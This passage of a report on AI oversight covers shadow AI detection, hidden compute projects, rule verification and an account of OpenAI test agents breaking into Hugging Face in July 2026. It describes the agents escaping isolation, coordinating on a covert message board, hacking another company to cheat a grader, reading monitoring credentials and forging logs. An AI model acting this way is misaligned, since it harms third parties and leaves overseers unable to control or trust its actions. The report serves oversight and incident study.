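An employer can examine its own network, computers and accounts, which gives it far more evidence than a website or a decoy. It can look for unapproved AI tools in several places:

- Traffic logs show which internet services the company's computers contacted, and the security team can compare them with a list of known AI services. The logs usually don't show what an employee typed, and the list may leave out new services.
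- Software inventories list the programs and browser extensions on company computers. An inventory can reveal an agent such as Claude for Chrome, which websites find hard to distinguish from a person.
- Expense records show AI subscriptions that staff have charged to the company, but not free accounts or those that employees pay for themselves.
- Account settings show which outside applications have permission to read an employee's mail or files. This is often the best place to look for an agent that someone has connected to company data.

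False alarms are less of a problem here than in the search for hidden data centres, because unapproved tools are much more common. If 30% of staff use them, and a check catches 60% of those staff while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else, about 84% of its flags would be correct. In the earlier example of a national search for ten hidden sites, less than 1% of the flags were correct, even though the test was far more accurate.

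### What surveys find

Surveys agree that unapproved AI use is common, but not on how common:

- Cybernews asked 1,003 employed Americans in August 2025, and 59% said they used AI tools that their employer had not approved, according to MarketingProfs. Among executives and senior managers the figure was 93%, as Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports.
- The password company 1Password surveyed 5,200 office workers in 2025 and got a figure of 27%, according to Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*.
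- The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the control of their IT department, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* adds that the survey covered 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026.
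- KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) says that 44% of employees have used AI in ways that break their organisation's rules. This could include putting confidential data into an approved tool.

The survey results differ partly because the questions did. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said that their direct manager knew about the unapproved tools and supported their use, so much of this activity was not secret. Several of the organisations behind these surveys also sell security products, equipment or advice, so they benefit commercially if the problem is large.

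An often repeated figure of 90% counts companies rather than employees. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study which found that employees in over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. A company with a thousand employees could count towards the 90% even if only a few of them did this. The study was fairly small, with interviews at 52 organisations and survey answers from 153 senior leaders.

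An anonymous survey can still help a company judge how well its checks work. If 300 of 1,000 employees admit to using unapproved tools and the company can identify only 120 users from its logs, it is finding about 40% of them. The true share is probably lower, because some people will not admit to it even anonymously.

### What company checks miss

An employee can photograph a document with a personal phone and send it to a chatbot over the mobile network. The traffic does not pass through the company's systems, and the software is not on a company computer. The employer might notice text that reads as if a chatbot wrote it, but that is weak evidence.

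Locally run models are hard to detect for a different reason. A standard Ollama installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so neither an internet-wide scan nor a scan of the office network would find it. Once the employee has downloaded a model, using it creates no outside traffic. One of the most common models in Xu and colleagues' scans is only 271 megabytes, about the size of a short video. A software inventory could find Ollama on an employee's company laptop, but not on a personal one.

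AI features inside approved software are easy to overlook because nobody has to install anything. A supplier may add an AI assistant to a program the company has used for years. The program is already on the approved list, its traffic may go to the same addresses as before, and the cost may be part of the existing subscription. Someone has to read the supplier's update notes and contract terms, or check the program's settings, to find out that the assistant exists and where it sends the company's data.

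## How unauthorised actions by AI agents came to light

AI companies can read their own agents' logs, but they do not always notice when those agents misbehave. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed first, and OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were responsible.

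The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Some timelines, including Fortune's (2026), start on 9 July because they include the agents' earlier activity on other machines.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts. Several alerts together pointed to an intrusion. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off their access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

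Hugging Face's second account, published on 27 July, is less flattering. According to a summary by noze, an IT consultancy, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them or prioritised them highly enough in time. The two accounts are compatible if the AI system connected the alerts late. Hugging Face has since changed its procedures so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

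Hugging Face concluded that the attacker was an autonomous AI system from the thousands of rapid actions spread across many short-lived machines, but it could not tell which model the attacker used. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified itself five days after the public disclosure.

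### Warnings at OpenAI before the break-in

OpenAI staff had already seen related behaviour three times.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | No response reported | 46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | The on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop | 14 |
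| 5 July | After a server failed, staff found that an intruder had gained administrator rights on it | They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these warnings. That is fair for the first two, but on 5 July OpenAI did act, mistakenly treating the problem as a faulty server. The leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although the on-call team had come across it eight days earlier. Agents reached the internet again within two days of the rebuilt server going online.

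Much of the evidence had also gone unread. The first message on the board dates from 12 May, 60 days before the break-in. OpenAI already had software that monitored some models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. But it mainly covered agents that wrote code for OpenAI's staff, not agents in research tests.

After the break-in, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs and found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training. The more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had become much more common over the course of one training run behind the model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI could have found this trend earlier if it had known to look for it.

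### How the two investigations came together

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving user identities and permissions. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role in the break-in.

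While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to replace them, but Hugging Face had already replaced two after its own investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

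Besides the credentials, Hugging Face had come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account, and three matching details are much harder to explain as coincidence than one. The credentials alone might have been weak evidence, because some were publicly available online and other people could have found them.

Neither company could easily have solved the case alone. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, and OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them to the attack. A smaller victim might not have kept a list of the stolen credentials, or might have replaced them without telling anyone.

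### Reconstructing what the agents did

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying it recovered them from the agents' own logs on a rented machine. An attacker who deleted those logs would have left a much less complete record.

The logs were also hard to read. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys because the agents had encoded their data. The agents sent their traffic through ordinary public websites, so a filter that blocks addresses with a bad reputation would not have stopped them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected the material because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and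 finished in hours what it says would normally take days.

A separate reconstruction, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers the other end of the attack. It describes what two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

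They compared the two sets of records and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate every agent from the others. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received a task that was impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat the program that graded it. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

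To test how complete their evidence was, the researchers also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the results, they estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, which the board's records did not cover.

More worryingly, some records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the log show one command while it ran another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. But its automated search missed several cases that the researchers knew about, and a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. The agents seem to have wanted to fool the grading program rather than human investigators, but a false log can also mislead investigators.

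OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. The claim and the transcripts may concern different runs or different copies of the logs, because OpenAI was discussing the models' behaviour in training as well as in tests.

There was too much text for the researchers to read themselves, so they left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data at one point and sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. A different company's model would have been a more independent check.

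OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response from the questions. METR confirms much of what the agents did, but the account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### Detection speed and agent speed

Hugging Face's reconstruction contains 7,677 actions for 11 July, the busiest day, an average of one every 11 seconds. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access about 46 hours after they first ran code on its systems. Even a response within a day, which would have been quick against many human attackers, would have come too late to stop the agents from taking control of those groups of machines.

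Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune, so the total overstates how much the agents achieved. Failed attempts can help defenders because each one may leave a trace. But they also add to the evidence defenders have to sort through, which Hugging Face named as one of the ways AI agents make defence harder.

OpenAI's response on 19 July was faster but still slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03, and staff began to stop the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors used by the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

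OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. At the pace of 11 July, agents could take about 320 actions in that hour. That is enough to do some damage, but the agents needed 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems.

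According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI developed and tested the system already knowing what had happened, and has not given a false alarm rate. An alert also might not have changed the outcome, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The rule that staff must pause when in doubt may be as important as the software.

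The monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend to do. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but these agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suggest the agents may not have learned to treat their chain of thought as something a grader would read, because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on it.

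### Other incidents in 2026

Several other incidents became public in the same year. Blank cells in the table are unknown.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When others were told | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
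| OpenAI incident involving Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | | 30 July | |
| Incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May | | September | |
| Incident in an OpenAI training run | 20 September | | By 25 September | OpenAI |

OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident between six and eleven weeks after it happened, and the Australian government heard about it after 84 days. Slow detection caused part of the 84-day delay, and slow reporting caused the rest. For Anthropic and Google, the known dates show only that at least three months passed between the first events and the announcement. The companies may have noticed much earlier and spent the time investigating, or they may have noticed late.

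Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed before the developer did. In the Medicare case, the developer apparently knew first, which is worse for the victim because it can't change its passwords or check for damage until someone tells it. Two cases are too few to say which order is more common.

The incident of 20 September became public within five days. By then OpenAI had spent two months investigating the July break-in and was watching its agents more closely, so the short delay may reflect better monitoring. This incident may also have been easier to spot.

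### Incidents missing from the record

The table includes only incidents that someone noticed and made public. If people detect and disclose half of all incidents, five known cases imply about ten in total. If they detect and disclose one in ten, the total is about 50. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably varies with the type of incident. An agent that crashes a server or steals credentials from a company with a good security team is more likely to be caught than one that reads a file without permission.

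The delays in the table are probably too short for the same reason. An incident that takes a year to discover could not yet appear in a list of incidents from 2026.

In its own investigation, OpenAI found an incident that could easily have stayed hidden. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project used other people's Hugging Face credentials, which they had found online, to create files and a small program on the platform. OpenAI found no sign that this was connected to the July attack. It disclosed the incident only after the larger break-in gave it a reason to review its records.

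Many other cases are known only in outline. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in an earlier report. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Consistent logs would make companies easier to compare. At present, a company that reports more incidents than its rivals may have worse-behaved agents or may just be looking harder.

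Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often agents misbehave, because calculating a rate also requires the number of runs in which nothing happened. For the July attack, that number is known only roughly, since METR says OpenAI's experiments launched "tens of thousands" of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% used the message board.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in one of its tests. These actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, assuming the runs were independent.

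The institute's figure partly avoids the selection problem because it includes the uneventful runs. It still depends on the reviewers recognising every unsanctioned action. If they missed half of the affected runs, the true number would be 20 out of 122, or 16%. The rate may also be quite different in ordinary use, where agents have different tasks and safeguards. OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software its customers use.

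## How large a hidden project could stay hidden

An AI agent can hide in ordinary network traffic, but a secret project to train a powerful model needs chips, electricity, buildings and staff. Each of these leaves different traces, so searchers can look for the same project in several ways, and it stays secret only if all of them fail.

### Combining several methods

Suppose satellite images have a 30% chance of exposing a certain hidden site, electricity records 40% and informants 50%. These numbers are invented, because there are no published detection rates for AI sites that someone was trying to hide. If the three methods are independent, the chance that all of them miss the site is the product of their miss rates. The chance that at least one succeeds is

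1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 79%.

Three mediocre methods can therefore add up to a fairly good one, but further gains come slowly. A fourth method with a 50% chance would raise the total to about 90%, and reaching 95% would take six independent methods at 40% each.

Now suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a rival has such a site, and all three methods find nothing. The probability that the site exists falls to

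(0.20 × 0.21) ÷ (0.20 × 0.21 + 0.80) ≈ 5%.

This result assumes that a search of an innocent country never produces a false alarm. It also depends on how likely analysts thought a hidden project was before the search. If they had started at 50%, the same failure to find anything would lower the probability to 17%.

The true figures are likely to be worse because the methods tend to miss the same sites. Suppose a third of hidden sites are deep underground, generate their own power and have a small, loyal staff, and all three methods miss them. To keep the same average detection rates, the methods would have to catch 45%, 60% and 75% of the other sites. Together they would then expose about 95% of those sites, but only 63% of all hidden sites. If they found nothing, the estimated chance that a hidden site exists would be about 8.5% instead of 5%. Even if the methods could find all the other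 sites, that chance would still be nearly 8%. Lowering it further would require a method that works on the well-hidden third.

A government that knows how others search will choose the kind of site they are most likely to miss, so the well-hidden share could be much larger than a third.

Analysts often have several weak hints instead of a clear detection. Suppose researchers stop publishing, a chip order has no obvious customer and a new substation appears, and each is three times as likely if a hidden site exists as if none does. If the hints are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability of a hidden site from 20% to 87%. But if all three reports came from one unreliable informant, the same calculation would give a probability that is much too high.

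### Size limits with and without concealment

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that sites that aren't deliberately concealed are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, with a sharp decline below that. With concealment, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares their estimates with the time a cluster would need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the former US reporting threshold, if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

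| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About a month | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | Nine to ten months | Mostly detectable | Possible to hide |
| 1,000 | About 8 years | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | About 80 years | No distinctive outward sign | Harder still |

Sites that someone might be able to hide are therefore large enough for a serious violation. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute, but it could pass the threshold about 12 times a year.

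These limits apply to a single site, and a project could have several. The project's total size is limited by the number of untraced chips, perhaps a million after further research. A million H100-equivalents in one place would be almost as large as Colossus 2 and very hard to hide, but the same chips could equip ten sites of 100,000 each.

The 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's image classifier alone, so it shows that a project of that size can be detected, but not that a smaller one cannot. Koopmanschap and Barten describe their knowledge of concealment as very uncertain, and the range of 10,000 to 100,000 is a judgement, not a statistical interval. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A state that used consumer graphics cards, which the estimate excludes, or corrupted its own inspectors might hide more than the estimate suggests.

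### What hiding costs

At $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, 100,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion to $4 billion. A large state could afford that, but hiding the project would be harder than paying for it, because precautions against one method of detection tend to create evidence for another.

| Type of concealment | Cost to the hider | What could still reveal the project |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller sites | More places to build, supply and staff for the same compute | Chip records, purchases and informants |
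| Underground sites | Slow, expensive construction, and heat that is harder to remove | Images of the digging, vibration sensors nearby and construction workers |
| Own power supply | A power plant and its fuel | Images of the plant, thermal images and fuel supplies |
| Ordinary-looking buildings | Limited room for cooling, and so for chips | Electricity records, thermal images and inspections |

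Overhead images may show little of an underground site once it is finished, but excavating it takes a long time and involves people who would not otherwise know about the project. Western intelligence agencies found out about Iran's Fordow plant even though it was built under a mountain.

None of the four types of concealment removes the chips from the manufacturer's records or keeps the staff quiet. Chip tracking and informants are therefore especially valuable against a well-hidden project, although a state can weaken both through front companies and intimidation.

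Training spread over many small sites is harder to detect, because each site may be too small to stand out. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes to counter this by changing the draft treaty's definition of which clusters owners must register. The definition already limited computing capacity, and the change would also limit chip memory. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. The other countermeasures are to move existing chips into monitored sites when the agreement begins, protect and reward whistleblowers, and allow challenge inspections.

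MIRI concludes that such a network would be highly unlikely to stay secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. That is plausible, but the estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger scales nobody has tried. The number of sites also overstates the number of people who could expose the project, since one technician can look after many sites without knowing what they are for.

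### A model of a hidden national project

The most detailed public model of a hidden AI project accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to find nearly all existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI gradually. They do this to avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they soon far exceed human ability. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

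In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, explains the basic estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. They would rely on the visibility of large data centres and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Tracing 98.5% of chips, as forecast, would be far better than anyone has done so far. Epoch AI traced 78% of chips to an owner, and even a million untraced chips would be about 5% of the total. Two governments with access to confidential sales records should do better than outside researchers, but those records are least reliable for chips that someone has deliberately diverted.

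A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the model's main estimate, which is that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both countries act competently. The range is an 80% interval, so under the model, there is a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

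In its reply, the AI Futures Project notes that the median is "before accounting for detection". The estimate probably covers only the diversion of chips before the agreement, not the chance of finding the project once it is running, which would explain the apparent contradiction with the phrase about evidence. Because the model requires unambiguous evidence, it might count some diversions as successful even though the United States strongly suspects them, and a suspicion could be enough to demand an inspection.

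One branch of the scenario describes a smaller Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which combines an underground site with its own power supply. The AI Futures Project gives it about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of the world total would be doing AI research and development, so the hidden project would have roughly 0.5% of the compute that the rest of the world uses for the same purpose.

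A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would still need around 250 MW in late 2028 if computing per megawatt at big sites improves as Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site. A load of that size would be easy to see in an ordinary building.

How long the hidden project would take depends mainly on how much a shortage of compute slows research. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times less compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 200 times less compute would be about 60 times slower, or about 18 to 120 times slower across that interval.

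A reader asked why the hidden project needs more than ten years to do what an open race would have finished in about one. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little of it. A slowdown of somewhat more than tenfold is below the range in the simple calculation above, probably because the hidden project could use the research that the plan would require companies to publish.

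The group expects that someone would very likely detect a hidden project of this size, but it is more confident that the world could confirm by 2040 that no such project exists. That confirmation depends on new technology, including reliable lie detectors and ways to inspect AI work without revealing secrets. A team member puts the chance of such lie detectors in this scenario at about two thirds.

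The team did not agree on the model as a whole. According to the AI Futures Project's list of open questions, many members had "different intuitions" about hidden projects while writing the scenario, and the group remains very uncertain. Its uncertainty about the slowdown comes mostly from not knowing how fast AI software is improving today, and it thinks further work could improve the analysis considerably.

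### Objections to the model

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the AI 2040 scenario assumes the political change its plan depends on. He cites the group's own estimates, in which individual authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and they see a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Inspections would probably stop if the agreement collapsed, so a hidden project that needs more than a decade might outlast the system designed to find it.

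Other critics doubt that limited compute would hold a project back for so long. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover a learning method so efficient that modest hardware could produce superhuman AI. Another commenter replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, but gives no evidence for the figure. If the first commenter is right, a search that found every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents could still miss a dangerous project.

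A reader of the AI Futures Project's research list makes a related argument, assuming that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the top speed of one H100. On that assumption, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million brain-sized systems with the right software, which does not exist. Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary widely. The AI Futures Project replies that this possibility is a reason to slow research on algorithms while allowing declared compute to grow, because a hidden project can get new algorithms but not new chips.

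A different critic thinks the group worries too much about hidden projects. The critic wants to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, puts the chance that espionage would uncover a hidden project at over 70%, and argues that chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If so, a project lasting more than ten years would have to replace all its chips at least twice. Chips may last longer than five years, but any replacements would give investigators another chance to find the supply route.

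The AI Futures Project answers that 100,000 hidden chips would matter more if the rest of the world had given up advanced AI. In Plan A, a project of that size would compete against declared data centres with hundreds of millions of H100-equivalents. After a complete halt, it might have no competition. The critic responds that a world full of computers and robots also gives a hidden AI more to take over. A government with a secretly superior model could use it to plan how to seize some of the declared compute, then run the model there. The group does not think it is obvious whether hidden chips would matter more under Plan A or after a halt.

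### What shifts the balance over time

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a dangerous project can fit into a smaller site each year. Suppose a project needs a million H100-equivalents today. If the requirement halves every year, it will drop to 10,000 in about six and a half years. If it falls threefold a year, the same drop will take just over four years, and if it falls tenfold a year, it will take two years.

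Better chips have a similar effect. The satellite limit of about 10 MW applies to power, and each new generation of chips does more computing with the same power. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, a 10 MW site would have about 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. A hidden project benefits only if it can obtain the newer chips.

Detection is improving too. Thermal satellite images are getting sharper, and image-analysis software could compare pictures of every large building site in a country from month to month, if its false alarm rate is very low.

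If chip tracking ensures that every new chip enters a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow, and will shrink over time as chips break. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests it could also shrink because people who know about the chips change their minds, new officials disclose them, or owners sell them to a government buy-back programme. Intelligence agencies would also have more time to look for them.

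If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell far enough, a state might no longer need the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the state could then build a secret factory for simpler chips, though they expect the factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

These trends seem to make large projects easier to detect and small ones easier to hide. Sharper images and better software help little with a site that looks ordinary from outside, and chip tracking becomes less useful once a few old or consumer chips are enough. Astral Codex Ten concludes that once researchers can train dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, no agreement between distrustful states can work, because anyone could hide a few computers. Alexander expects this to happen within decades at most. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions on research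 could slow the decline in the compute required.

### Detection before a decisive advantage

A hidden project only has to stay secret until it gives its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that other states can no longer stop or punish it. Detection therefore has to come early enough for other states to respond before that point.

If the chance of detection is the same each year, the total chance depends heavily on how long the project takes:

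| Chance of detection per year | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% |

A search that is almost useless against a one-year project can therefore be fairly good against a ten-year one. This is why the model's estimate that the project would take more than a decade matters as much as its estimate of how many chips China could hide. If better algorithms cut the project to two years, a 10% annual chance of detection would add up to only 19%.

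The same reasoning applies to smaller projects, which are harder to spot but have to stay hidden for longer. Based on the AI Futures Project's estimate, a project with a tenth of the compute takes about six times as long, so its overall risk of detection is lower only if its annual risk falls by more than a factor of six. Moving from 100,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents might reduce the annual risk from satellites by that much, but probably not the risk from informants, since the smaller project still needs many of the same specialists.

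Other states also need time to confirm a detection and decide what to do. If this takes a year, they have to find a ten-year project within nine years, which barely changes their chances, but they have to find a two-year project within one year, which cuts their chances from 19% to 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine the response to a detected violation, so their size limits do not show which sites other states could find early enough to act.

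Detection can discourage cheating even when it is not certain. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies an idea from cryptography, the covert adversary, who cheats only if there is a good chance of not getting caught. A government that behaves this way will comply if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. If the chance of detection is one in three, the penalty must be more than three times the expected gain. A one-in-three chance may be enough to deter a state that hopes for a modest commercial lead. A state that expects a decisive advantage has far more to gain, and it need not fear a penalty that would come only after it has succeeded.

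## Which rules on AI can be verified

The chance of detecting a violation depends on the rule as well as on the sensors. A cap on large data centres is easier to check, because satellites can photograph the buildings, than a limit on how a company uses its own model, which may involve a few computers and their users. The table sorts six possible rules by what an inspector would have to observe, from most to least visible.

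| Rule | Main evidence | Access needed | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on large data centres | Satellite images, power records, chip counts | None to begin a search; a visit to confirm | A concealed site, or many small ones |
| Registry of AI chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, location checks | Chipmakers' records and owners' buildings | Chips sold before the registry began, or false owners |
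| Limit on training compute | Chip-hour accounts, power measurements, reruns | Declared data centres, plus a search for others | Training at a hidden site |
| Ban on certain workloads | The programs, data and models themselves | The chips' memory or traffic | A banned job that looks like a permitted one |
| Limit on a company's internal use of a model | Records of every copy and what it did | The developer's own systems | A copy on a few unmonitored chips |
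| Ban on certain agent behaviour | Agents' logs, tests, victims' reports | The developer's logs | Nobody notices the behaviour |

### Rules on hardware

An inspector can check a cap on computing capacity without knowing what the chips are doing, which avoids the difficulties of classifying workloads. Baker and colleagues point out that it is enough to collect declarations of ownership and show that no large undeclared clusters exist. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to be the first task that becomes impossible as the permitted size falls. A cap also restricts harmless computing as much as dangerous training.

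A registry has to be extremely accurate to support a strict rule. If it covered 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, about 20,000 would be missing. That many H100s running at 40% of their top speed could pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the former US reporting threshold, in less than five months.

### Rules on what the chips compute

Baker and colleagues divide the task of verifying a limit on training compute into four checks, all of which are needed: that the declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rule, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared data centres.

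A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding a secret job in a declared building but only a 30% chance of finding a secret building, a cheat would choose the secret building. Better power sensors in the declared building would not help. A cheat could also split a forbidden run equally between the two places. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

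Rules that require something are easier to verify than rules that forbid something. Suppose a company must run a particular safety test on a model it sells. Inspectors can rerun part of the test and compare the results without searching the country for hidden chips. If the rule instead forbids companies from training a model that would fail the test, inspectors have to account for every large cluster.

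A ban on certain workloads depends on their content. Training on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses may use the same power and produce the same traffic pattern as training on harmless sequences. Baker and colleagues therefore consider workload classification too coarse for such rules. Specialised models can also be small, like the Chinese satellite company's military image model, which needed only 16 chips.

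### Rules on models and agents

Limits on internal use are even harder to verify. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100 chip. Testing a company's public products would not reveal a copy that only its staff use. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's weights inside one well-guarded data centre and monitoring it closely. This could work if the guarding began before anyone copied the weights.

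Evidence that an AI agent has broken a rule usually appears after the event. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal calculations, but the paper describes their methods as too immature to convince all experts. For now, checking whether agents obey a ban on hacking depends on logs and on victims noticing the attacks.

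A rule may fail to prevent harm even when compliance with it is perfectly verified. For example, proving that a company trained a model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations does not show that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that achieve their purpose as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Thresholds in proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten found specific thresholds in four proposals from 2025: the draft treaty, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table shows how many H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, would reach each banned total in a year.

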